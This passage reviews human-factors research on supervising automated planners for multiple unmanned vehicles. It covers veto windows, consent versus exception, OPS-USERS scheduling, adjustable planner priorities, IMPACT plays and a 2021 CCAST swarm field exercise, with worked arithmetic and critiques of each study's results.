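For n aircraft, visits of d seconds and a window of w seconds, the unseen share is ((n − 1)d − w) / (nd), or zero if that is negative. Adding a sixth aircraft would raise the unseen share from one fifth to one third.

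The supervisor also needs time to judge each proposal. If that takes 10 seconds, a proposal with only 5 seconds left will expire before the supervisor finishes. The table assumes that a supervisor who finds a proposal stays with that aircraft until he or she has judged it.

| Veto window | Proposals that lapse unseen | Proposals unseen or found too late to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
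| 30 seconds | 1 in 5 | 2 in 5 |
| 40 seconds | None | 1 in 5 |
| 50 seconds | None | None |

A longer window delays every good plan that the supervisor does not approve early. If the window grows from 30 to 50 seconds, an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second covers another 500 metres on its old course. In the two-drone case, a 50-second window would have left only 10 seconds of the time available.

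With an alarm, the planner can keep the 30-second window. A supervisor who responds at once can spend 10 seconds judging the proposal and have 20 left. But each alarm interrupts the round. Answering the alarms takes 10 seconds of each minute if every aircraft makes one proposal every five minutes, and 50 seconds if every aircraft makes one a minute, which leaves almost no time to watch for anything else. If four proposals arrive together, the fourth takes effect before the supervisor can judge it. The alarm must also be distinctive, unlike the tone at Nogales.

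Management by consent can be faster than management by exception. In the same round, a silent proposal that needs approval would wait an average of 16 seconds for the supervisor to arrive, and 40 seconds at most. Adding 10 seconds for judgement gives an average of 26 seconds, slightly less than the 30-second veto window. The advantage of management by exception is that it limits the delay when the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

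Real supervisors do not check the aircraft on such a regular schedule. In one of the fast MAUVE sessions, a participant became confused about one aircraft's route and left it circling for over seven minutes while managing others. No practical veto window would last that long, and a planner that needed consent would have had to wait the whole time.

### Choosing between consent and exception

None of these experiments gave supervisors the same proposals under both arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues in which management by consent did better than management by exception with several unmanned aircraft, but their own results favoured management by exception on several measures. Which arrangement is better probably depends on the decision.

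Requiring consent is most justified when the supervisor cannot reverse a decision and it may depend on information the planner lacks. In MAUVE, the supervisor received the order to spare a target as a message, and the automation followed the old plan until the supervisor acted. If the automation had needed approval to fire, a distracted supervisor would have missed a chance to fire instead of hitting the wrong target. This protection fails if the supervisor approves out of habit, has too little time to check, or cannot see what else the plan will change. It can also fail through delay, as in the two-drone case.

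Management by exception works best when the planner is usually right, delay is harmful, and the supervisor can undo a mistake. The rescue robot's choice of the next room meets these conditions. Management by exception becomes dangerous when the supervisor is distracted for longer than the veto window, or learns of a reason to object only just before the action. Supervisors may also stop checking a planner that has been right many times.

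A system can act by exception on some decisions and require consent for others. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a high level of automation for routine tasks and another form of support for critical ones. In MAUVE, for instance, the automation could arm a weapon by exception but need consent to fire it. People also approve schedules in the OPS-USERS simulator, and remote staff confirm some robotaxi decisions. For the two drones, the planner could route an aircraft around bad weather by exception but need consent to take one off its patrol.

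## Revising schedules with an automated planner in OPS-USERS

In the MAUVE simulator, supervisors rerouted aircraft and reassigned targets by hand. A later MIT simulator, OPS-USERS, left this work to an automated planner. The supervisor decided which tasks the schedule should include and had to approve each new schedule, an arrangement called management by consent. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the system and an experiment on whether people improved on the planner's own schedules.

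The supervisor had four simulated vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Together they had to find moving targets, track those that were hostile or unknown, and destroy the hostile ones.

### From a search task to a bid

A vehicle with spare time can search for targets without instructions. The software divides the area into cells and estimates the probability that each contains an undiscovered target. After a vehicle has looked at a fraction f of a cell, the software multiplies that cell's probability by 1 − f. For example, a probability of 0.4 drops to 0.1 after a vehicle has seen three quarters of the cell. The vehicle then takes the path with the highest total probability of revealing a new target.

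The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so each vehicle plans only four waypoints ahead. It may keep searching a nearly exhausted area because a better one is more than four waypoints away. The supervisor can correct this by right-clicking on a neglected part of the map and creating a search task with a priority and a time window.

When a vehicle finds a target, the supervisor identifies it as hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a priority. The software schedules return visits before the target's position becomes too uncertain. For a hostile target it also creates a task for the armed drone, but only the supervisor can release the weapon. The software schedules refuelling by itself.

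The vehicles share out the tasks in a kind of auction, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. In the first phase, each vehicle selects the tasks that would add most to its own plan and bids the amount they would add:

bid = score of the plan with the task − score of the plan without it

Suppose a new search task would raise the boat's plan from 10 points to 13 and the helicopter's from 8 to 12. Each vehicle bids the increase, so the boat bids 3 and the helicopter bids 4. In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids and the helicopter wins the task, although the boat's plan would have had the higher total. The two phases alternate until no vehicles have conflicting assignments. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the process took less than a second.

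The vehicles do not need to know each other's routes to bid, and they can continue their plans if they lose contact with the ground station. The supervisor cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle. A separate copy of the planner in the ground station predicts how the tasks will fit together, and the supervisor approves a set of tasks based on that prediction. The vehicles may later swap tasks, so a supervisor who has approved a search of the north-east knows the search is in the plan but cannot be sure which vehicle will carry it out.

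### Comparing schedules and adding tasks

The main screen showed a map, a timeline, a chat window for orders and a graph of expected and actual performance. When the planner found a schedule that it scored at least 10% higher than the current one, a "replan" button turned green and flashed. A later version lowered the threshold to 5%.

The button opened a comparison screen with three large shapes. The grey shape represented the current schedule, the green one the planner's proposal, and the blue one a working copy that the supervisor could change. The working copy started out identical to the proposal. A grid in the upper half of each shape showed how much of the area the vehicles would search, and three bars below it showed what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule included. The shape with the most colour represented the best schedule by the planner's measure,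 so the supervisor could compare the schedules at a glance.

To add a task, the supervisor dragged it into a triangle marked "assign". The planner tried to build a schedule that included it, and the blue shape changed to show the result. If the task did not fit, it popped back out of the triangle. The supervisor could repeat this with other tasks, then accept the working copy, accept the original proposal, or cancel and keep the current schedule.

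A task might pop out because the vehicles had too little time, too little fuel or higher-priority tasks. Each cause called for a different response, perhaps allowing more time, waiting for a vehicle to refuel or raising the task's priority. But the task moved the same way on the screen in all three cases. One participant in a later experiment complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle.

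The planner also did not account for faults like the one at Nogales. It modelled uncertainty about the targets, but treated the vehicles as certain to keep working and complete their tasks.

### People against the planner alone

Cummings and colleagues gave 31 people about half an hour of training, followed by three 10-minute missions. They compared the results with 27 missions in which a single operator always obeyed the planner, to represent the planner working alone. This operator opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted every proposal (usually within half a second), and never created extra search tasks.

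| Measure | Difference when people guided the planner |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with frequent prompts, but no significant gain with prompts every two minutes |
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets were under track | No measurable gain; the planner already managed 79% to 99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = 0.974) |

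The gains are consistent with how the planner searched. People could see neglected areas beyond its four-waypoint horizon and judge when an area was worth a second visit. They could add little to tracking, which depended on rapid calculations about the positions of several moving targets and vehicles. Once the supervisor had identified a target as hostile, the armed drone followed fixed rules, shadowing the target and waiting for permission to fire.

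The 50% figure describes only the nine of 31 participants who consistently followed the instruction to review the planner's schedules when prompted. Cummings and colleagues analysed only these nine, who changed about 30% of the schedules they reviewed. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts and performed significantly worse, so the average gain for the whole group must have been smaller. Cummings and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that operators who refuse to work with a planner can make the whole system perform worse.

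The nine played more video games than average. None had military experience, and participants who did tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, so the result is weakest for the people most likely to do this job.

The comparison also combined two kinds of help, since the nine could create search tasks and change schedules, while the obedient operator did neither. Most of the gain might have come from sending the vehicles to neglected areas, which would not require a schedule-comparison screen. A group that could create search tasks but had to accept every schedule would have separated the two effects.

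### How often to ask for a new plan

OPS-USERS could usually produce a better schedule about every 10 seconds, so it might have prompted a participant 60 times in a 10-minute mission. The experimenters held back most of these schedules and prompted each participant every 30 seconds in one mission, every 45 seconds in another and every 120 seconds in the third, or about 20, 13 and 5 times per mission.

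Prompts every 30 seconds were too frequent for the nine participants in the main analysis, who searched less of the area and found fewer targets than with prompts every two minutes. With prompts every 45 seconds, they did about as well as with prompts every two minutes.

The obedient operator searched more of the area as the interval grew, and caught up with the nine at two minutes. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this happened because new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved schedule, which left the vehicles free to search in the meantime. The obedient operator still found fewer targets, so searching more of the area did not make up for searching the wrong places.

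Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, summarises the wider results as showing that rapid replanning raised workload and lowered performance. Among the nine, however, the share of time they were busy did not differ significantly between intervals (p = 0.080) and averaged 44%, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance drops. The two analyses appear to draw on the same participants, so neither independently confirms the other. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the nine coped best with the prompts.

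Frequent prompts to review the schedule leave supervisors less time for other work, as do alarms about plans that will run unless vetoed. If each review takes 12 seconds, reviews take up 40% of the mission when prompts come every 30 seconds and 10% when they come every two minutes.

A planner can reduce this burden by proposing a schedule only when the improvement is worth an interruption. Cummings and colleagues point out that planning algorithms rank a schedule as better even if it scores only 1% higher, while a person may be satisfied with the one already running. A planner that proposes schedules at fixed intervals doesn't account for this difference, and it delays urgent revisions as much as trivial ones.

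### Changing what the planner aims for

About 35% of participants in the replanning experiment were frustrated with the planner, according to Clare. Some wrote that its priorities differed from their own. Participants could add tasks to a schedule, but they could not change the objective function, the formula the planner used to score and rank schedules. This formula favoured schedules that included many tasks, especially high-priority ones, and that kept switching times short.

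Adding tasks one by one can be a slow way to correct a mismatch between the planner's formula and the supervisor's wishes, because the planner keeps proposing schedules that suit its formula and the supervisor has to keep repairing them. Clare expected that changing the formula would produce suitable proposals sooner. Plays, which are ready-made task templates, are another way for supervisors to express what they want, but Clare thought they might be too limiting for a fast-changing mission.

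In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested the idea with 30 people. The new planner could take account of five quantities.

| Quantity | Effect of making it a priority |
|---|---|
| Area coverage | The vehicles searched as much new ground as possible and ignored the supervisor's search tasks |
| Search and loiter tasks | The vehicles went to places that the supervisor had chosen |
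| Target tracking | The vehicles revisited known targets |
| Hostile destruction | The armed drone received tasks to attack hostile targets |
| Fuel efficiency | The vehicles flew or sailed more slowly and refuelled less often |

Ten participants used a fixed formula. Another ten had radio buttons, which let them choose one priority at a time, and the last ten had checkboxes, which let them choose any combination. Each chosen priority had a weight of 1.0, and the other quantities had a weight of 0.05. Hostile destruction had a weight of zero unless the supervisor chose it, so that the planner would not schedule attacks against the supervisor's wishes.

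### How different weights select different plans

Suppose the planner has two schedules, P and Q, and scores each from 0 to 1 on coverage and tracking. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a quantity that is not a priority has no weight. A third schedule, R, is a compromise between P and Q.

| Schedule | Coverage | Tracking | Coverage only | Equal weights | 55% coverage, 45% tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
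| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.630 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.65** | 0.635 |
| R | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | **0.644** |

When coverage is the only priority, the planner selects P. If the supervisor also ticks tracking, the planner selects Q, which scores 0.65 to P's 0.60. This shows the supervisor that P was the best choice only while tracking did not matter, which is useful if new orders have just arrived to follow every known target closely.

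The switch from P to Q does not show the supervisor how close the decision was. If the planner had underestimated P's tracking score by 0.1, the correct score would have tied P with Q. The switch also does not show which targets P would have lost, or whether they were important. The weights do not account for anything outside the formula, such as a report that one of the targets is carrying hostages.

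Schedule R also remains hidden. It is the only schedule that scores at least 0.6 on both quantities, so a supervisor who wanted to avoid a serious failure on either might well prefer it. But it has the highest weighted score only when coverage has between about 53% and 58% of the weight. A supervisor can never select it using checkboxes that turn each priority on or off.

Clare and colleagues chose on-off controls because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. They suggest that later versions could let supervisors rank the quantities or rate each one high, medium or low. Finer controls would make more schedules available but give supervisors more settings to try under time pressure. Showing two or three closely matched schedules with their separate scores might be quicker.

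### Results with changeable priorities

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes, from searching widely to searching two particular areas, then to tracking targets closely, and finally to destroying all hostile targets. Clare's thesis, which covers the same experiment, gives the average results.

| Average result | Fixed formula | One priority | Any combination |
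|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, same orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| Targets found, changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Area searched, same orders | 60.6% | 62.0% | 64.3% |
| Area searched, changing orders | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Time targets tracked, same orders | 89.5% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Time targets tracked, changing orders | 87.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |

None of these measures differed significantly between the three interfaces. The largest gap was in targets found under constant orders, where people with the fixed formula did worst. The statistical test pooled both missions, and with only ten people per interface it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the benefit of changeable priorities for finding targets was smallest when the orders changed, which is when they should have helped most.

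The clearest advantage of the checkboxes was in situation awareness. The experimenters measured this by asking questions about the mission in the chat window, and by sending intelligence about unidentified targets and checking whether participants updated the targets' labels. People with checkboxes answered more accurately than those with radio buttons (p = 0.013). They also answered more accurately than people with the fixed formula, but that difference was just short of significant (p = 0.057). People with either checkboxes or radio buttons updated more labels correctly than those with the fixed formula.

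The comparison of labels has a weakness because people with the fixed formula could not stop the planner from scheduling attacks while the orders forbade them. To refuse an attack, they had to click a button that changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many never changed it back. Clare therefore left this group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in the mission where the orders changed. The extra relabelling may also have lowered the group's situation awareness scores.

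Radio buttons helped people pursue a single goal. In the first five minutes of changing orders, when the main task was to find targets, participants with radio buttons found more than either of the other groups. But they had to keep switching between priorities, and changed the formula an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people with checkboxes.

Three participants in the radio-button group destroyed hostile targets when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If all 30 participants had been equally likely to make this mistake, the chance that all three would be in the radio-button group is about 3%. The planner scheduled attacks only when hostile destruction was the priority, and the supervisor then had to approve each launch. Each strike therefore required two separate human decisions, and requiring consent to fire was not enough to prevent these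 mistakes.

Clare had expected the changeable formulas to reduce the time people spent on the comparison screen, but they did not. They did not add measurable workload either. At some points in the mission, people with checkboxes responded to messages faster than those with the fixed formula. They also rated their own performance and confidence higher than either of the other groups. Satisfaction with the planner's schedules did not differ significantly between the groups, and one participant with checkboxes still felt the need "to trick it into doing things".

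Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned missions for several drones before take-off, with instructions to favour valuable targets and short missions. Plans made using an interface with a fixed formula scored best on those two measures. When participants could change the formula's weights, they also considered risk and distance, and they trusted the resulting plans more. This suggests that a supervisor's changes may lower the official score because the supervisor cares about something it leaves out. The changes may also lower it because the supervisor has made a mistake, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

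### Editing one assignment and refitting the rest

A supervisor who knows exactly what is wrong with a plan may find it easier to change that part directly. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues tested a disaster-response system that allowed this. If the planner sent aircraft A, B and C to points X, Y and Z, the supervisor could send A to Y instead. The planner then divided X and Z between B and C.

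The planner used the max-sum algorithm, which represents aircraft and tasks as a network. Aircraft and tasks exchange messages about the value of each possible assignment until they settle on a good combination. When the supervisor assigns an aircraft to a task, the software deletes that aircraft's links to all other tasks, so the algorithm has to plan around the supervisor's choice. If an aircraft is lost, the algorithm removes it from the network and continues the exchange.

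Forty people worked in pairs, one assigning six simulated aircraft and the other watching their cameras. They used the planner in some missions and assigned every aircraft by hand in others. In half the missions, three aircraft dropped out at unexpected times.

The planner saved people effort when aircraft dropped out, when they needed an average of 32 fewer mouse clicks than without it. They rarely overruled it, making about five manual assignments per mission compared with about 25 without it. They did not find significantly more targets with the planner. They completed more tasks after aircraft dropped out, 5.9 on average instead of 2.6, but this difference just missed significance overall (p = 0.052) and was significant only for simple visits to a single point.

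The planner lowered workload only when aircraft dropped out, and then by about one point on the NASA-TLX (29.9 compared with 31.0). When nothing went wrong, workload was higher with the planner (35.2 compared with 28.9), although Ramchurn and colleagues say in their summary that the planner lowered it. A planner that is free to rearrange everything gives the supervisor something else to monitor, and one participant described watching the next allocation "from the corner of my eye".

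After editing one assignment, participants also sometimes disliked how the planner had rearranged the other aircraft, and changed those assignments too. Some found a better solution, which was to send two aircraft to an important area in advance so that one would remain if the other failed. They could do this with the existing controls, but they had to understand how the planner would react.

### Setting an end point and a time limit

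*Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (Lin and Goodrich, 2015), from Brigham Young University, describes a method that falls between changing the formula and editing assignments. The supervisor of a drone looking for a missing person chooses where a section of the flight should end and uses a slider to set how long it should last. The planner draws the best path within those limits and updates it as the slider moves.

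For example, the supervisor might give the drone 20 minutes of a 60-minute flight to reach a distant hill. If the drone needs most of that time to get there, the planner has little freedom. A nearer end point or more time would let the drone search more on the way. The supervisor then plans the remaining 40 minutes the same way.

Lin and Goodrich compared this with steering the drone by hand and with joining standard search patterns, such as spirals. Twenty-six students tried all three methods in two scenarios while answering chat messages. The score was the probability of finding the person, as a percentage of the highest probability any participant achieved in the same scenario.

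| Method | Average score | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 59.4% | 61.5 |
| Standard patterns | 72.8% | 49.2 |
| End point and slider | 94.6% | 48.9 |

Most participants also beat the same planner working alone. But a stronger planner, which took longer to refine its paths, did better on its own than the average participant in the harder scenario. Lin and Goodrich found that setting a single end point and taking the best of three attempts was enough to reach about 99% in both scenarios, though most participants set more than one end point. A few well-chosen limits may therefore be more useful than close control, and part of the advantage of human guidance may disappear as planners improve.

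The limits could still produce surprising plans. If a participant set an end point in one region, the drone might spend most of its time in another and reach the chosen region only at the end. This could be the most efficient path, but participants were using the end point to specify where the drone should search, when it only set where the drone would finish.

The students planned each flight before it began, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for revising a plan during flight. A supervisor could use the slider during a mission, but the target, the weather and the remaining fuel might change while the supervisor compared paths.

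### Entering preferences in a fighter cockpit

Under a design from the German Aerospace Center, fighter pilots would revise plans for several accompanying drones while flying their own aircraft. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, propose a screen that compares the current plan with alternatives A and B. In their example, an anti-aircraft missile system appears near an airfield that the drones are about to attack, and the planner offers two new ways to carry out the strike.

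Pilots are meant to enter their preferences into the planner, for instance when one plan is expected to be more successful and another puts fewer drones at risk. The paper explains how the screen presents plans, but not which preferences a pilot can enter or how the planner uses them. Ernst and colleagues developed the design with fighter pilots, but had not yet evaluated it with them.

Each plan has a single "mission success rate". In one example, the rate is 40%, with 60% compliance with the mission's objectives and 80% risk. Ernst and colleagues give no exact formula, but 40% is the unweighted average of 60% compliance and 20% safety (100% minus the risk). If a pilot's preferences gave compliance three times the weight of safety, the same plan would score 50%. The pilot might think the mission had become more likely to succeed, even though only the weights had changed.

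## Calling plays for a dozen vehicles and for a swarm

Supervisors who change weights, end points or single assignments are adjusting a plan that software has already built. With a play, the supervisor starts by naming a kind of task, such as "watch this building", and the automation fills in the vehicles, routes and timings. The idea comes from team sports, where players practise a play in advance and work out its details on the field.

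Christopher Miller and colleagues applied the idea to unmanned aircraft in a 2004 paper on a system called Playbook. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023), which Miller co-wrote, describes a play as a set of broad constraints and objectives. Default settings, the automation or the supervisor can supply the details. A "monitor target" play, for example, breaks down into smaller actions. Some must be done in sequence, and others are alternative ways of doing the same job.

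A supervisor in a hurry can therefore name just the target, while one with more time can also choose the vehicle or the route. The automation decides the rest within the play's constraints. A play also has a narrower effect than a change to the objective function in OPS-USERS, which could alter every vehicle's schedule at once.

### One surveillance play in IMPACT

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built plays into IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one person defends a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) outlines how IMPACT handles a call for air surveillance of a building. An operator might make such a call after a guard reports movement near a fuel store.

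| Step | What does the work | What the supervisor sees or does |
|---|---|---|
| A task arrives | The Task Manager | Sees an icon for the task, placed by priority, and can open the chat message that prompted it |
| Calling the play | The supervisor | Chooses air surveillance and the fuel store |
| Choosing a vehicle | An intelligent agent | Sees a recommended vehicle, based on travel time, fuel use and other factors |
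| Planning the route | A cooperative control algorithm | Sees a route that avoids no-fly zones |
| Monitoring | An autonomics framework | Gets an alert if, for example, the vehicle will not arrive on time |

The late-arrival alert is a forecast, like the recalculated arrival time in the two-drone case.

The supervisor may have information that the agent lacks. For instance, the agent might recommend the drone closest to the fuel store when the supervisor needs that drone at the main gate. Under the Playbook approach, the supervisor can edit the play by specifying another drone, and the automation plans a route for it. In OPS-USERS, the supervisor could not specify a different drone.

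Ending a play can also require human judgement. A drone searching a road is finished when it has covered the whole road, but a drone watching a building could go on until it runs short of fuel. IMPACT lists the active plays, which helps the supervisor find those still using vehicles. If twelve vehicles are working on five plays, the supervisor can check five entries instead of twelve symbols on a map.

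### Comparing plans against ranked criteria

There is often more than one good way to carry out a play. IMPACT's plan comparison chart shows how several plans compare on ranked criteria, so the supervisor can see the trade-offs. For example, if three drones could watch the fuel store, the supervisor might rank arrival time first, then fuel, then lost patrol time.

| Plan | 1. Arrival | 2. Fuel used | 3. Patrol time lost |
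|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 minutes | 30% of the tank | 20 minutes |
| B | 5 minutes | 12% of the tank | None |
| C | 9 minutes | 8% of the tank | None |

A planner that followed the ranking strictly would choose plan A because it arrives first, even though it arrives only one minute before B, uses more than twice as much fuel and loses 20 minutes of patrol. If the drone has to arrive within six minutes, both plans are fast enough, and B is better on the other two criteria. The supervisor would do better to set a six-minute limit than to rank arrival time first.

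A ranking shows which criterion matters most, but not how much more it matters than the others. Supervisors using the chart must judge that themselves, whereas the fighter cockpit's "mission success rate" already includes that judgement in a single number.

The chart also takes time to read, because five plans and six criteria would give 30 values. The supervisors in the StarVis experiment gained nothing from predictions that covered all their aircraft. Other experiments have tested how well people judge the plans that IMPACT's agent recommends.

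### The evaluation with twelve vehicles

Behymer (2017), in *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles*, compared IMPACT's interface with a baseline. Eight people each completed four one-hour trials defending a base with twelve simulated vehicles, using each interface at two levels of mission complexity. They performed better with IMPACT and preferred it. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, also conclude that the system helped people manage a dozen vehicles effectively.

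Every participant used both interfaces, so differences in individual skill cannot explain the result. But eight people are a small group, and the experiment compared whole interfaces, so it does not show how much the comparison chart or the list of active plays contributed. Participants performed better with IMPACT and preferred it, but this does not establish that it lowered their workload, because a supervisor can get more done while working just as hard.

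### Which task does this play serve?

A supervisor with several plays running also has to remember the goal of each one. If a drone breaks down, the list of active plays can show which play has lost its vehicle. But to decide whether to replace the drone, the supervisor needs to know which task is now at risk and how urgent it is.

The Task Manager lists the supervisor's tasks by priority. Frost and colleagues tested it with 24 people, half of whom worked with a human teammate and half with an automated one. Teammates had separate vehicles. On a five-point scale, participants rated the Task Manager 4.46 on average for setting priorities appropriately and 4.42 for making the next steps clear.

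Despite these high ratings, participants asked for a clearer connection between tasks and plays. They also wanted to see at a glance how far each task had progressed and who was responsible for it. In the original version, they had to open a separate window to see which parts of a task were complete.

Frost and colleagues redesigned the Task Manager in response. Each task now has its own colour, and every play called for that task appears in that colour on all the displays. A bar under each task icon fills as parts of the task are completed, and separate columns show who is responsible.

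The colours should help when several plays serve one task, but the supervisor can no longer use them to tell those plays apart, as IMPACT previously allowed. If two drones are searching different roads for the same intruder, their plays will look alike, and the supervisor will need a label or some other cue. The study is good evidence of what users found missing, but Frost and colleagues had not yet tested whether the new design provides it.

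### Calling tactics for a swarm

Plays become more useful as the number of vehicles grows, because one call can direct many of them. The Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST) system used plays to direct far more vehicles than IMPACT did. A team led by Raytheon BBN built CCAST for a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that aimed to help infantry in cities with swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots.

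The supervisor, known as the swarm commander, wears a virtual reality headset and looks down on a three-dimensional model of the area. The commander calls "tactics", which Walker and colleagues describe as a narrower version of plays. To survey a building, the commander can select it and request the tactic in as few as two clicks. The rest of the process works as follows:

1. A central program, the dispatcher, picks five suitable drones. One has a camera facing down, for the roof, and four have cameras facing forward, for the walls.
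2. Each drone plans its own route and flies to the building.
3. The interface shows the five drones as a group and marks the tactic on the model. Pointing at the marker highlights the drones, and pointing at one drone brings up its battery level, connection, current tactic and route.
4. If a drone's battery runs low, another drone can automatically take its place.
5. The marker disappears when the tactic is complete. The commander can also end the tactic early from a side panel that lists every active tactic with its target, vehicles and state.

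The commander can specify more of the details, down to the individual drones. Uncrewed Systems' *Helping operators track bigger swarms* quotes Julie Adams, a member of the CCAST team, as saying that the commander can select a play and "make minor adjustments to it".

The team also wrote a mission plan before each session that linked many tactics in sequence. The commander started each phase with a signal. One signal might send drones to survey the western half of the town, and another the eastern half. Using separate signals for different regions reduced the risk of collisions over the launch area.

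A tactic does not record why the commander called it, so when two commanders shared the swarm in one trial, each could see which tactics the other had called but had to infer their purpose. Walker and colleagues suggest that a system that could express the goal behind a group of tactics would let one commander take over from another with less discussion. The Task Manager's users asked for something similar.

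### The 2021 field exercise

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from a November 2021 exercise at an army training town at Fort Campbell. The robots had to find and act on printed tags that stood for things such as intelligence, explosives and hostile fighters. Some tags had radio beacons that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

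Two commanders took turns, and both had helped develop the system. Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 sessions totaling about 22 hours. Because of rain, four sessions took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots.

On 16 November, the commander had 91 real robots available and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After 30 virtual robots joined, the commander brought the total sent out to 103 different robots. Walker and colleagues report that a single commander controlled up to 226 vehicles at some point in the exercise, and that the swarm surveyed every building in play.

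These figures show that one person could launch and direct a very large group, but not how well. The exercise had no comparison interface, and the missions and equipment changed from session to session. Also, not all of the 226 vehicles under control were working. Some that appeared idle had faults unknown to the commander and could not have accepted a task.

The number of tactics is also hard to interpret. Commanders issued an average of 147 per session in 2021, compared with 33 in an earlier exercise. Walker and colleagues attribute the increase to a better interface, which made tactics quicker to call. But a commander who has to keep rescuing stuck robots will also issue many tactics.

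Other people supported the commander by running the dispatcher, changing batteries, watching for hazards and reviving neutralised drones in the launch area. Team members also told the commander which tactics to call. "A single human" therefore refers only to the person who gave the swarm its commands.

### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. The estimate combined the workload from thinking, speaking, listening, seeing and physical effort. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room.

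Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached overload. Adams and colleagues give the figure as 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The overload was concentrated in certain periods. On 16 November, it made up 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes, when important visitors were watching.

The worst episodes had less to do with launching the swarm than with finding out what had happened to it.

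| Time | Estimated workload | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | 70.2, the highest in the exercise | Checking on blocked drones, and on whether returning drones had finished or been neutralised |
| 16 November, 10:43 to 10:46 | Overload for 3 minutes 35 seconds | Working out how many robots were active or neutralised, and how many drones needed new batteries |
| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | Overload for 4 minutes 15 seconds, the longest in the exercise | Trying to issue tactics while the communication system kept failing |

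The overall figure of 3.1% is uncertain because the headset had no eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead estimated the visual component using an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. But one of the commanders named vision as the largest part of his workload, at 35%. If watching a hundred robots takes more visual effort than watching one aircraft, the method underestimates the load.

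Stress probably made some estimates too high. It raises heart rate and breathing, which the method could count as physical effort. At one point on 16 November, the estimate for physical effort alone was 62.8, although the commander was not active enough to justify it. The commanders' own ratings of their workload were generally lower than the estimates.

### What the commander could not follow

Drones flew back to the launch area both when they had finished their tactic and when they had been neutralised. The flights looked the same, but a drone that had finished was ready for a new task, while a neutralised one needed a medic. The interface changed the colour of neutralised drones, but with dozens of small models in the air, the commander needed a total for the whole group. His workload was at its highest in the exercise when he was trying to work out that total.

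Delayed data caused a more serious problem. The robots needed a clear line of sight to the base station, so they lost contact inside buildings. At times the display showed positions that were at least half a minute old. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover 150 metres in that time. One commander recalled that they were "flying blind" but kept assigning tasks.

On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, a commander started a mission plan at 13:31, but the interface received no data from the robots for about four minutes. Almost immediately after the launch, drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky, probably because of the wind. Other team members asked for a recall, but the commander could not issue tactics until the data returned. He began recalling that model at 13:37. Like the Nogales crew, he was responsible for aircraft he could neither see nor command,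 although his colleagues could see them.

The commanders also could not always rely on the dispatcher to choose the right robots. It did not distinguish between real and virtual drones, so a commander who wanted only virtual ones had to select them individually. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the people working in the launch area. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles raised their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks.

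### FleetScape and the limits of watching each drone

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a newer design that has no plays. Like the CCAST interface, it shows a miniature three-dimensional model of the area, but the supervisor can still see their own surroundings. The drones inspect buildings automatically. The supervisor can zoom in on a drone, change its route by placing waypoints, or fly it by hand while the others continue. A separate board lists each drone's status and alerts.

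Six experienced drone pilots used FleetScape to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute sessions. Xu and colleagues paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions about the mission and the drones, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
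| Awareness of drone status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
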